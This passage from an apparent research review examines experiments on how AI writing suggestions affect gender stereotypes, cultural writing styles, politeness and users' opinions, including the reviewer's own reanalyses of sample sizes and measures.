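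How large would an experiment have to be to detect such a fall? The following calculation is this report's own and does not come from the paper. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula for the number of stories needed in each is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of women in the two groups. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With p₁ = 0.134 and p₂ = 0.089, the result is 7.84 × (0.116 + 0.081) / 0.045², or about 760 stories per group. (Using unrounded shares lowers it to about 740.) The experiment had 67 and 158, which gave it roughly a one-in-six chance of detecting the fall. To have an 80% chance with those numbers, the suggestions would have had to reduce the share of women to about 1.5%.

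Percentages make the two effects hard to compare, partly because unassisted writers chose women only 13.4% of the time. Conforming suggestions could lower that share by at most 13.4 percentage points, while challenging suggestions could raise it much further. Ratios account for this better. Conforming suggestions multiplied the number of men per woman by 1.6, from 6.44 to 10.29, and challenging suggestions divided it by 4.7. Challenging suggestions clearly had the larger effect on either scale, but the imbalance is less extreme than "a strong effect and none" implies.

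Conforming suggestions also came with a higher ratio in four of the table's five rows, a pattern consistent with a small real effect. The rise for presidents, from 14.67 to 34.33, is based on only three female presidents in each group, alongside 44 men in the unassisted stories and 103 in the others. One more woman would have lowered the higher ratio to about 26. When the three occupations are pooled, women make up 15 of 136 characters (11.0%) without suggestions and 26 of 341 (7.6%) with conforming ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

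The experiment therefore makes it unlikely that conforming suggestions nearly eliminate women from such stories, but it does not rule out a modest reduction. Even if there is no reduction, the keyboard does not remove the writers' own stereotypes. When they wrote without suggestions, 13.4% of the detectives' partners were women, about half of women's actual share of the job.

### Student reviews in German

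An earlier experiment also found that gender bias did not pass from a model to the people writing with it. In *Unraveling Downstream Gender Bias from Large Language Models*, Wambsganss, Su and colleagues (2023) studied 231 students who wrote reviews of business ideas in German. Of these, 52 were in a university course and received general advice on how to improve their reviews. The other 179 took part online and all reviewed the same business plan. Some of the online group wrote unaided, and the rest could accept whole sentences suggested by OpenAI's GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5.

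To measure bias, the researchers counted which words appeared close to male words and which close to female words. The score for a word w is

bias(w) = log [P(w | male) / P(w | female)],

where P(w | male) is the probability of finding w near a male word. A positive score means that w keeps company with male words, and zero means that it leans neither way. The average was 0.065 for students who wrote unaided, −0.099 with GPT-2, 0.115 with GPT-3 and −0.058 with GPT-3.5. None of the differences between these groups was significant. Scores varied so much from one review to the next that the spread within each group was more than twice as large as any gap between groups.

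This result makes Wambsganss and colleagues optimistic about AI writing support in classrooms. But it is weak evidence about whether students pass on stereotypes, because the suggestions they saw contained hardly any. The suggestions' bias scores were within 0.0001 of zero. The business plan was about ski instruction, which the researchers acknowledge is a neutral subject. A medical case might have turned out differently, since German has separate words for a male and a female doctor.

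The study provides more evidence about the model than about writers' choices. In its internal representations, the researchers' version of GPT-2 placed career words much closer to male names than to female ones, with a score of 1.57 on a scale from −2 to 2. A related test on whole sentences found no significant bias. A model can therefore contain a strong association that does not appear in its suggestions for a particular task. Someone who audits only the internal representations could expect a problem that users never encounter when writing about ski lessons.

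### Suggestions that lean positive or negative

Evidence that suggestions can push writing in either direction is stronger for tone. In a dissertation on predictive text, Arnold (2020) reports that people wrote more positive reviews when a phone keyboard suggested positively slanted phrases. According to Baumler and Daumé, negative suggestions had the opposite effect. They also cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote essays about social media. Those whose writing assistant suggested text critical of social media argued more often that it is bad for society, while those who received favourable suggestions argued more often that it is good.

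Suggestions influence writing even when nobody has deliberately biased them. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, in *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing*, asked people to write captions for images. Captions written with suggestions were shorter and contained fewer words the system had not predicted. In Arnold's experiments, suggesting whole phrases made the text more predictable than suggesting single words. If a model ranks "he" as the most likely pronoun for a doctor, its suggestions could likewise push writers towards a stereotype, though the caption study did not test this.

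Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022), in *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, studied how the tone of suggestions affects what people write. They asked 14 fluent, non-native writers of English in India to watch and review two little-known films. Participants wrote the first review unaided. For the second, they received phrase suggestions from a version of GPT-2 further trained on either very favourable film reviews (average rating 8.5 out of 10) or very unfavourable ones (average 2.5). Participants rated the film before writing, so the researchers knew how far each writer's opinion was from the slant of the suggestions. The writers thought aloud as they worked and later explained their decisions while watching a recording.

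Writers whose opinion matched the suggestions' slant mostly did not notice it. The suggestions had the most influence when they were somewhat more extreme than the writer's own opinion. One person gave a film 8 out of 10 but began the review by complaining about its slow pace. After a series of favourable suggestions, the writer worried about being "too much of a downer" and switched to praise. Another, who had given a film 5 out of 10, received mostly hostile suggestions and took them to be the internet's opinion of the film. This writer's review became harsher, and the writer believed it would have been kinder without the suggestions. A third writer resisted, toning down the suggested phrase "the movie is just boring" to "the movie did get boring to watch".

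Most writers dismissed suggestions that completely contradicted their opinion. Some kept part of the suggested sentence but reversed its meaning, for example by accepting "made it all the more" and replacing "interesting" with "tiresome". One writer was so annoyed by suggestions that repeatedly praised a mediocre film that the review became more negative than its opening.

An acceptance rate would not capture some of this influence. After seeing a suggestion that praised the film's writing, one participant rejected the praise but went on to discuss the writing, calling it weird. Suggestions had more influence on people who had not yet decided what to write next than on those with a sentence already in mind, who were more likely to ignore them. Bhat and colleagues can show how suggestions influence tone but not how often or by how much, because they studied only 14 writers, who always wrote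 the unaided review first and about a different film.

The evidence is weaker for smart replies, the short ready-made answers that email and messaging apps offer. *Who Wrote this?* (Wenker, 2023) reviews the earlier research. In one laboratory experiment, messages written with smart replies had only marginally more positive emotion words than messages written without them. Other research found that writers often tone down replies that are too cheerful. Ordinary emails also tend to be positive, so it is hard to tell how much of the replies' cheerfulness is bias. Wenker concluded that it was not yet clear whether biased smart replies lead to biased behaviour.

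Wenker describes a predictive writing app whose experimental models suggested "him" after a mention of an investor and "her" after a mention of a nurse. The developers then blocked all suggestions that contained a gendered pronoun. This stops the app from suggesting a stereotyped pronoun, but it also rules out suggestions that challenge the stereotype and leaves the choice to the writer. In Baumler and Daumé's experiment, writers who had no suggestions wrote about at least six men for every woman in each of the three occupations.

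### Why tone may be easier to change

Baumler and Daumé suggest two reasons why their results differ from the earlier ones. First, people's stereotypes may be more firmly fixed than their opinions about a film or social media. Psychologists have found that implicit associations between groups and traits are hard to change for long, whereas people revise weaker beliefs more readily when given new information. Second, their keyboard offered single words, while many of the experiments on tone and opinion used phrases, sentences or whole paragraphs. A longer suggestion can supply an argument along with the wording, and takes more work to replace.

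Tone can also shift gradually, unlike gender in these stories. A reviewer who finds a film mediocre can move a little towards "terrible" in each sentence without feeling that they have changed their mind. But a detective's partner is a man or a woman from the first name or pronoun onwards, and the rest of the story has to agree. Someone who has pictured a man will therefore find a suggested woman completely wrong rather than slightly off, and Bhat and colleagues found that writers mostly dismissed such suggestions. Accepting a suggested man changes nothing, because the writer was going to type that anyway.

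Challenging suggestions raised the share of women among detectives' partners from 13% to 42%. They would have had very little effect if every writer had already pictured a man, so many participants probably had not pictured anyone. They were continuing a stranger's story for pay, and most of those who wrote about the doctor without suggestions never gave the doctor a gender. Similarly, the reviewers who had not yet decided what to say next were the most open to suggestions. Baumler and Daumé warn that the lack of a plan may have made their participants easier to influence than people who write for their own purposes.

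No experiment described here tested these explanations directly by varying tone and stereotypes in the same task, or by comparing single words with whole paragraphs for both. The researchers measured shifts in tone on different scales, so a rise of 29 percentage points in the share of women is not obviously smaller than those shifts. The length of suggestions matters most for applying the results to current chatbots, which can write an entire story for someone to edit. Stereotypes might pass into the text more easily that way. But experiments could exaggerate the effect, since Baumler and Daumé point out that paid participants have less reason than ordinary users to check that a long suggestion says what they mean.

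## What happens to writers whose own group is misrepresented?

Suggestions that misrepresent the writer's own group can affect the text in two ways. One is erasure, where the group's own way of writing disappears. For example, an Indian writer whose keyboard suggests "Christmas" may write about that instead of Pongal, a harvest festival, or may drop the details and turns of phrase that made the text recognisably Indian. The other is exoticising, where the writer still describes their own culture, but as an outsider would, for example by praising an everyday dish for its "aromatic" spices.

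Most of the evidence concerns how suggestions affect the finished text. Some also covers how writers feel about that text and how readers judge the writers.

### An experiment in India and the United States

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in their country since birth. Each wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, celebrity, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The first three topics invite open references to a culture, while the email was meant to bring out values that people rarely put into words, such as how to address a superior. As they typed, 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up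 to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o. The rest wrote unaided.

The first food the model suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas, although the researchers had not asked it for Western suggestions. In a preliminary test, the model made Indian suggestions when the text already contained Indian references, so Indian writers had to start describing their culture before they got relevant help with it.

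Indian participants still used the suggestions more than Americans did. On average, they accepted 25% of suggestions, compared with 19% for Americans, and suggested text made up 53% of their essays, compared with 42%. Agarwal and colleagues point to earlier research in which people writing in a second language also used suggestions more.

Suggestions cut the average task time from 278 to 180 seconds for Indians (35%) and from 232 to 161 seconds for Americans (30%). The two reductions did not differ significantly. Agarwal and colleagues report greater efficiency gains for Americans in their abstract, but they use a different measure there, a person's writing speed divided by the number of suggestions that person accepted.

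That measure gives lower scores to people who accept many suggestions, because it divides their whole speed, including what they would have managed alone, by the number of suggestions they accept. In an invented example, two people each write 20 words a minute unaided and gain 2 words a minute from every suggestion they accept. The one who accepts two suggestions writes 24 words a minute and scores 12, while the one who accepts five writes 30 and scores 6, although each suggestion helped them equally. Agarwal and colleagues left out essays with more than seven accepted suggestions, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Indians also edited or deleted an accepted suggestion in slightly more of their tasks (63.5%, compared with 59.4%), so they may have had to work a little harder for their gains. The experiment does not show that they saved less time, however.

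### How the essays became more alike

To compare essays, the researchers used a model that converts each text into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its content and wording. The similarity of two essays with embeddings a and b is

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated. Agarwal and colleagues calculated it for every pair of an Indian and an American essay on the same topic. The average was 0.48 when both groups wrote unaided and 0.54 when both had suggestions, a difference of 0.44 standard deviations. Essays also became more alike within each country, by 0.26 standard deviations in India and 0.33 in the United States. Some of the convergence therefore comes simply from everyone using the same model.

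To measure how far each group's writing had moved towards the other's, the researchers compared each country's essays written with AI suggestions with the other country's unaided essays. Suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unaided American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unaided Indian writing by 0.12. The shift leans modestly towards American style. This result is less certain than the paper's very small p-values imply, because the main comparison treats 6,960 pairs of essays as independent when they come from only 118 people.

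Indians' writing may have changed more simply because more of their text came from the model. Agarwal and colleagues reply that heavier reliance is itself a cultural difference, and that adjusting for it would hide a real harm. This is a good answer about what happens to Indian writers in practice, but it doesn't show that the same amount of suggested text changes an Indian's writing more than an American's.

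A second test used a classifier to predict the writer's country from the embedding. It was right for 90.6% of unaided essays and 83.5% of co-written ones. For the emails alone, accuracy fell from 82.9% when unaided to 60% when co-written, and always guessing "India" would have been right for 55% of the co-written emails. Emails about leave don't contain cultural references, such as biryani or Bollywood stars, that could identify the writer's country, so this is the best evidence that suggestions affected how people wrote as well as what they wrote about. However, there were only 118 emails, and stock phrases such as "finds you well" are easy to accept in this kind of message.

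Vocabulary explains some of the convergence between Indian and American essays. Without suggestions, Indian essays repeated words more often than American ones, and with suggestions this difference disappeared. The vocabulary within each Indian essay became more varied, even as Indian essays as a group became harder to tell apart from American ones. Corrected grammar does not explain the convergence, since suggestions reduced errors by similar amounts in both countries.

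### Sushi, Diwali and biryani

The suggestions seem to have had little effect on what Indians chose to write about. Sushi was the favourite food in three of the 36 co-written essays and none of the 24 unaided ones. Christmas was the favourite festival in five of the 36 and three of the 24. The share of Indians who chose an Indian celebrity was slightly higher with suggestions (23 of 36, or 64%, by the list of names in the paper's appendix) than without (54%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues report a fall to 44%, or 16 of 36, but 16 is the number of different Indian celebrities, some of whom several people chose.

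The model's first celebrity suggestion was almost always Western and never matched the celebrity an Indian participant finally wrote about. People who already have a favourite actor in mind can ignore the suggestion "Sylvester Stallone", much as Baumler and Daumé's participants overrode the suggestion of a woman when they had already pictured a man.

The descriptions offer more support for the researchers' concerns. In an unaided essay on the festival of Diwali, one participant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. A co-written essay called Diwali a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". An unaided essay on biryani, a rice dish, described cooking it in the Malabar style and serving it with lemon pickle and date chutney, while a co-written one praised its "rich flavors and spices". Agarwal and colleagues argue that such phrases subtly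 exoticise Indian food.

Other examples in the same paper point the opposite way. The unaided biryani essay calls nutmeg an "exotic" ingredient. A co-written essay on Ugadi, a new year festival, describes the morning prayers and the offering of a special dish to the gods in more detail than the unaided essay printed beside it. The researchers analysed the essays by hand and did not report how often each kind of description occurred. Their data therefore show partial erasure, in which Indian writing became less distinctive but usually remained recognisable. Some essays can plausibly be read as exoticising, but nobody has yet measured this.

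### Politeness at work

Even fluent participants in India were mostly writing in a second language. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) avoided that complication by having 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write in their own languages. Each wrote three emails to a supervisor, asking a favour, disagreeing or refusing a task. They wrote the first unaided. For the other two, they could call up a complete AI-generated draft, which was direct for one email and deferential for the other. The researchers counted apologies, hedges, polite request forms and similar markers per 100 words.

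Japanese emails written without help contained significantly more of these markers than American ones. The direct draft lowered the Japanese count by 3.70 and the American count by only 0.53. The deferential draft raised the American count by 4.90 and the Japanese count by 0.23. An assistant whose drafts are foreign to Americans can therefore move them away from their usual style as readily as it moves anyone else.

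Sakai and colleagues conclude that people drift more when a draft clashes with their culture. Simple arithmetic may be enough to explain the pattern. If w is the weight of the draft in the finished email,

finished style = (1 − w) × own style + w × draft style,

so the shift equals w × (draft style − own style). Participants kept so much of every draft that, on average, 87% to 95% of the words in their emails came from it. With w that high, nearly everyone ends up close to the draft, and those who started furthest away move the most. They don't have to be more easily influenced than anyone else.

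*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) uses averaging models of this kind to describe repeated exchanges between writers and an assistant. In the simple version above, if two groups share one assistant and give it the same weight, the gap between their styles shrinks to (1 − w) times its original size. If the assistant already writes like one of the groups, only the other group's style changes.

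The shifts are probably smaller in everyday use than in this experiment. Sakai and colleagues chose the drafts that differed most in style and analysed only people who had called up both, which excluded 36% of the Americans and 3% of the Japanese. All three models also wrote more deferentially when prompted in Japanese, so a Japanese employee would usually face less of a mismatch.

Models also seem especially likely to remove politeness markers when they rewrite finished text. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*, Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) asked five small open models to make Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English "more professional". The models removed 71.5% of the tracked politeness markers, such as "kindly" and "respected sir", compared with 37.1% of distinctive vocabulary. Asking the models to preserve regional expressions reduced the average loss by 29%. Navneet and colleagues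 conclude that nobody has to choose between clarity and cultural voice, although the models in their study that stayed closest to the original meaning also removed the most markers. No speakers of these varieties judged the results, so it is unclear which changes they would have welcomed.

### Inclusion, control and ownership

A writer may also notice that the suggestions sound like somebody else. *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication* (Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 738 US adults, who wrote to a manager to ask for a promotion. Some received self-assured suggestions from GPT-4, some received hesitant ones, and a control group received none. Research on workplace communication associates assertive language with men, so the researchers expected women and gender minorities to feel more included by the hesitant suggestions.

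The study measured inclusion by whether participants agreed that the assistant "was made for people like me" and sounded like their own writing. Neither the style of the suggestions nor the participant's gender made a significant difference to inclusion. Among women and gender minorities, 52% said the self-assured assistant sounded like them, and 46% said the same of the hesitant one.

The style of the suggestions affected everyone's sense of control and ownership. About 61% of people with hesitant suggestions felt a lot of control over the writing, compared with about 48% of those with self-assured ones. About 55% of people with hesitant suggestions strongly felt that the message was their own, compared with 43% of those with self-assured ones. Yet people used the self-assured suggestions more. These made up 55% of their text, compared with 45% for the hesitant ones. An assertive assistant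 suits a request for promotion, so people may have accepted its help even though it made them feel less like the author.

In a follow-up analysis, Kadoma and colleagues combined control and ownership into a five-point agency score. They found that feeling included was more strongly linked to agency for women and gender minorities than for men. When the assistant wrote half the text, their model implies that each extra point of inclusion went with 0.47 more points of agency for women and gender minorities and 0.27 more for men. Inclusion also went with a smaller loss of agency from relying on the assistant. For women and gender minorities who felt fully included, the model predicts almost the same agency whether the assistant wrote none or all of the text. For those who felt least included, it predicts 2.8 points less agency when the assistant wrote all of it than when it wrote none. But the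 researchers did not plan this analysis in advance, and they measured inclusion after the task, so people who already felt in control may have judged the assistant more kindly.

*Beyond Fairness Metrics* (Kadoma, 2026), a doctoral dissertation that includes this study, summarises it as showing that a mismatch between a tool's style and a user's voice can undermine inclusion, control and ownership. But the experiment found no effect on inclusion, and it did not measure how assertively each person normally writes, so it does not show whether mismatch caused the loss of control and ownership.

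### When the software imitates a dialect

Dialect speakers describe feeling more excluded. For *Should AI Mimic People?* (2025), Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues interviewed 13 Black Americans and watched them use Google Docs and ChatGPT. Participants said that autocorrect changed their slang and spellcheckers underlined their names, and one concluded that the technology "wasn't built for us". Some had begun to doubt their own English. One feared that children would think the software's English was the only correct kind.

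When Basoah and colleagues asked ChatGPT to continue participants' messages in the same voice, the result could be worse than standard English. One participant compared it to Black characters' dialogue in 1970s films and found it "almost disrespectful". This is close to exoticising, except that the caricature comes from the model and the writer can reject it. Other participants still wanted software that could use African American English well.

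*My LLM might Mimic AAE* (Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues, 2025) found similar preferences in a survey of 104 Black Americans, who wanted to decide for themselves when a model uses African American English. They tended to prefer mainstream English as the default in formal settings and were more interested in the dialect in informal ones. With suitable prompts and examples, models could produce text that Black American raters found about as authentic as transcripts of real speech.

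### What a dominant style offers

Participants in Basoah and colleagues' study also valued help with sounding professional. One thought it could get people past the first screening of a job application. She also described how corrections helped her parents, whose first language is not English, deal with business vendors. Another said that after using Grammarly "you sound like an American person, or like a Caucasian person", but rejected the idea that being American and being Caucasian are the same.

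Second-language writers may gain the most from AI writing tools. *AI-Assisted Writing Is Growing Fastest Among Less Established Scientists in Non-English-Speaking Countries* (2025) compares scientists' publications before and after ChatGPT's release. Scientists in English-speaking countries published more, but the gap was modestly smaller among those whose use of AI had grown most. The researchers could not rule out that more productive scientists adopted the tools sooner.

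*Reheat Nachos for Dinner?* (2026) provides firmer, experimental evidence that the kind of help matters. Non-native speakers wrote messages containing new English slang. Native speakers understood the messages significantly better when the writers could read an AI explanation of the slang than when they had no help. Having a model rewrite the message brought no significant improvement. A writer who understands an expression can use it and still keep the rest of their style.

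Fluent writing can also hurt writers if readers suspect a machine wrote it. Kadoma, Metaxa and Naaman (2024), in *Generative AI and Perceptual Harms*, showed people human-written press releases attributed to fictional freelancers. The researchers had added wordy phrases and rare words to half of the releases to make them sound more like AI. Readers' willingness to hire fell from about 75 out of 100 when they were sure a human had written the text to about 40 when they were sure it was AI. The drop was similar across gender, race and nationality. Readers may also have suspected AI because they disliked the text, so suspicion may not explain the whole drop. They suspected East Asian freelancers somewhat more often than White ones (42% of the time compared with 35%), but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers accounted for writing style.

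Earlier detection software could mistake plain English for AI-generated text. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT simplified the vocabulary of American schoolchildren's essays to resemble that of non-native writers. The share that detectors wrongly labelled as AI-generated rose from 5% to 57%. Detectors could therefore flag second-language writers who wrote simply, and human readers could suspect those who used an assistant to sound more sophisticated.

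The case for adopting a dominant style is strongest when a stranger with power over the writer will judge the text quickly, as with a job application. The writer benefits at once and is usually the best judge of whether it is worth it. Sakai and colleagues also point out that communication norms have always changed. Stopping people from using machine help to write this way, in order to protect diversity, would place the burden on those already at a disadvantage.

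The case against removing markers of a writer's style is strongest when the reader shares the writer's conventions. "Kindly" can express respect for a superior in Indian English, and a Japanese manager may find a blunt refusal rude, so removing such markers takes away part of the message. Each person who switches also makes the original style rarer in what others read, and perhaps more conspicuous in those who keep it. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* describes a similar trade-off, in which a shared assistant may make individuals easier to understand while reducing the diversity of the population's language. Assistance might also lead people to write more in a minority language without much narrowing its variety. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026) suggests this for Hakka, a Chinese language, but provides no data.

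The effect on writers depends largely on whether they chose the change. Someone who asks a chatbot to make an email sound American can ask for the opposite next time. Participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study had no such option, because autocomplete gave them no way to state a preference. They could only keep typing until the suggestions matched what they wanted to write.

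## Does the influence last after the writing is done?

A keyboard that suggests "he" for a doctor may change one message without having a lasting effect on the writer. The feedback loop can run through that person only if there is carry-over, meaning that some influence remains after the suggestions stop.

The influence could last as a changed attitude or as a habit that shows up in later unaided writing. Researchers have mostly looked for changed attitudes, using a survey soon after the writing task. Their largest experiments concern opinions on public issues such as the death penalty, not stereotypes about groups of people. The evidence on stereotypes comes mainly from tasks where people look at pictures or make judgements and write little or nothing.

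### An early experiment on opinions

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest had an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3, which offered to continue their text whenever they paused. For one group, hidden instructions told the model to explain why social media is good, and for the other, why it is bad. At first, the model tended to adopt the participant's opinion when the participant had argued strongly for it, so the researchers repeated the hidden instruction just before the participant's latest sentence. An assistant without such instructions might promote a particular opinion less and repeat the writer's own opinion more.

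After the writing task, though not immediately, participants answered a survey question about whether social media is good for society. Of those who had written unaided, 35% said yes, compared with 45% of those who had received favourable suggestions. Favourable suggestions shifted attitudes by 0.22 standard deviations and critical ones by 0.19, while the opinions in the posts shifted by about 0.5. The two measures are not strictly comparable, but the assistant seems to have changed what people wrote more than what they later said they believed.

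Few participants noticed the slant. Only 30% of those who disagreed with the model, and 10% of those who agreed with it, said its suggestions were not balanced and reasonable. At the end of the study, the researchers also asked participants what they had thought before the discussion. The suggestions had affected these answers too, by 0.14 standard deviations. People may have misremembered their earlier opinion, or adjusted their answer to match the ones they had just given. In either case, asking people afterwards is an unreliable way to find out what they originally thought.

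Jakesch and colleagues tested one topic in one writing session. They described the shift as "likely transient" and no greater than the effect of ordinary advertising, and left the question of how long it lasts to later research.

### Larger experiments, with warnings

Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including Jakesch, followed this up with two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Both were preregistered, meaning the researchers recorded their plans in advance.

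*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the first experiment, in which 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others could press the tab key to accept suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour the tests. A third group had no autocomplete but read a list of the model's arguments before writing. Everyone then answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones to hide the study's purpose.

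People who had written with the biased suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the model's position than those who had written unaided. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes the scale as running from 1 ("no") through 3 ("not sure") to 5 ("yes"). An average shift of half a point could mean that half the people moved one point, or that a few changed their minds completely.

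The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the autocomplete. If suggestions worked only by bringing certain arguments to mind, reading the same arguments in a list should have worked about as well. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, an early version of the paper, concluded that part of the influence came from people building the biased views into their own writing. The published abstract, available in beSpacific's *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues; Synthetic Sources?*, concludes only that easier access to biased information does not fully explain the effect. The more cautious conclusion is sensible, because autocomplete appears repeatedly, in the middle of a sentence, just when the writer is looking for words, whereas people can skim a list once and forget it.

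About 30% of the people with autocomplete accepted no suggestions, and according to Dolan their attitudes shifted too. These people were not a random sample, since they chose to reject every suggestion. In the earlier experiment, participants who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions. If the same was true here, the people who accepted nothing probably included a larger share of opponents of testing than the control group did, which would make the measured shift smaller than the real one.

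To avoid relying on participants' memories, the second experiment recorded the opinions of its 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote. Each then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. This time the suggestions came from GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. For example, someone who began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view" might see a suggestion that it should be illegal because the US Constitution prohibits cruel and unusual punishment. Participants who saw the suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the position in the suggestions, while the control group did not.

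However, the gap of several weeks came before the writing task and the final survey came after it, so both experiments measured the influence over minutes rather than days. Dolan notes that it is still unclear whether the shift lasts for weeks or months, or grows with repeated use.

Most participants did not realise that the assistant had influenced them. About three-quarters of those who received AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", Science News reports. The researchers expected telling people about the bias to help, since similar warnings have had some success against misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some participants before the task and told others straight afterwards, but neither measure reduced the shift. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*, "We told people before,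 and after, to be careful."

The warnings did not prevent the shift, so lack of awareness of the bias cannot be the whole explanation. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear next to the biased suggestion to have any effect. Warnings may also fail because they give people a reason to distrust a suggestion but no idea of their own to write instead.

### Judging a suggestion before having an idea

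*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré et al., 2026) provides some support for that possibility. Nineteen people wrote about social media with an opinionated assistant, then watched a replay of their session while being interviewed. They described pausing to think, seeing a suggestion within about two seconds, and starting to consider whether they agreed with it. "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing", one said. "I'm reading the sentence." Standard theories of writing assume instead that people search their memory for ideas first and then put them into words.

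Many participants accepted any suggestion they did not disagree with, then added examples from their own lives. One had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Another said that misinformation and hate speech would not have come to mind without the assistant. Like the film reviewers in India, people who rejected a suggestion sometimes still wrote about its topic.

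Participants felt in control because they could reject or edit any suggestion, but they had no control over which ideas the assistant showed them. This could explain how people who accept no suggestions can still change their minds. A writer who rewords a suggested argument and illustrates it with a personal memory has, in a sense, made the case to themselves, and Bhat and colleagues point to research showing that people find their own arguments more persuasive than other people's.

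The team also analysed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues. Because the logs come from that experiment, they help explain its result but cannot independently confirm it. On average, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than people who wrote unaided. Suggestions were on their screens for almost two minutes of a roughly four-minute session, which fits the interviewees' accounts of reading and judging them.

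To trace ideas, the researchers sorted the text into 20 topics, such as bullying or staying in touch with family. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic roughly quadrupled the odds that the essay mentioned it. The odds were still 1.65 times as high when counting only the words that people typed themselves. That increase would, for example, raise a topic's chance of appearing in someone's own words from 20% to 29%.

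Some of this association probably runs the other way, because the assistant continued whatever people had already typed. Someone who started writing about bullying was more likely to see suggestions about bullying. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their study is not strictly causal. The comparison between groups is stronger evidence, since the assistants were assigned at random. People with the critical assistant devoted more of their essays to addiction, bullying and loneliness than people who wrote unaided, although this includes text they accepted from the assistant.

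### Why opinions may be a poor guide to stereotypes

None of these studies measured stereotypes about groups. Whether their results apply to stereotypes depends on why attitudes shifted, which the experiments could not determine. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations. People may have adjusted their stated attitude to avoid contradicting what they had just written, which psychologists call reducing cognitive dissonance. They may have inferred their attitude from their own essay, as self-perception theory predicts. Or the biased arguments may have been fresher in their minds.

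The first two explanations apply less well to a story about a doctor. Someone who writes that the death penalty is cruel has stated a view and may feel bound by it, but someone who continues a story with "he" has made no claim about doctors in general. They have nothing to be consistent with and little from which to infer their own views. The third explanation applies to both cases, since someone who has just written about a male doctor may find it easier to imagine another. But the weaker effect of the list of arguments suggests that fresh ideas account for only part of the shift in opinions. Suggestions might therefore change stereotypes less than they change opinions.

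An employee evaluation falls somewhere between a story and an opinion essay because it expresses a judgement. The University of Chicago's *Who gets hired, paid and liked* describes an experiment in which suggestions that stressed analytical skill and confidence largely removed the gap between the salaries that evaluators offered "Jennifer" and "John". Beyond the text itself, the suggestions influenced only a decision about the person the evaluators had just described.

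*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments, with 782 participants, that measured stereotyping more directly. Participants looked at photographs of strangers and chose character traits that matched their first impression. Earlier raters had scored each trait by how strongly they associated it with women or men. Participants judged 24 faces alone, then another 24 with advice they believed came from an AI. The advice consisted of recommended traits in two experiments and a GPT-3.5 description built around such traits in the other two.

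Advice that fitted gender stereotypes made participants' choices more stereotyped than at the start. In Baumler and Daumé's story experiment, by contrast, suggestions that fitted stereotypes had no significant effect. The task may explain the difference, since participants here had to choose two traits for every face, whereas a writer can leave out a doctor's gender. Advice that went against stereotypes reversed the original bias, though people followed it less readily. They followed it more when GPT-3.5 put the traits in a description than when they saw only the recommended traits. However, Allan and colleagues measured these effects only while the advice was on the screen. They would have needed a third set of faces, shown without advice, to test whether the stereotyping lasted.

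### What happens when the help stops

*Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (Vicente and Matute, 2023) did include a stage without AI help, in a task unrelated to social groups. Participants looked at images of made-up tissue samples, each with 2,500 dark and light cells. Half learned that a sample with more dark cells than light showed a fictitious disease, and the other half learned the opposite rule. A supposed AI labelled 50 of 60 samples correctly and mislabelled the other ten, which were all 40% dark and 60% light.

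In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who had the AI's advice misclassified an average of 2.2 of these ten samples, compared with 0.7 among those without it. The advice clearly made mistakes more common, but the typical participant still resisted most of the AI's errors. In the second experiment, 100 people classified 60 samples with the AI and then 25 without it, while another 99 worked unaided throughout. The people who had used the AI kept making its errors after the advice was gone.

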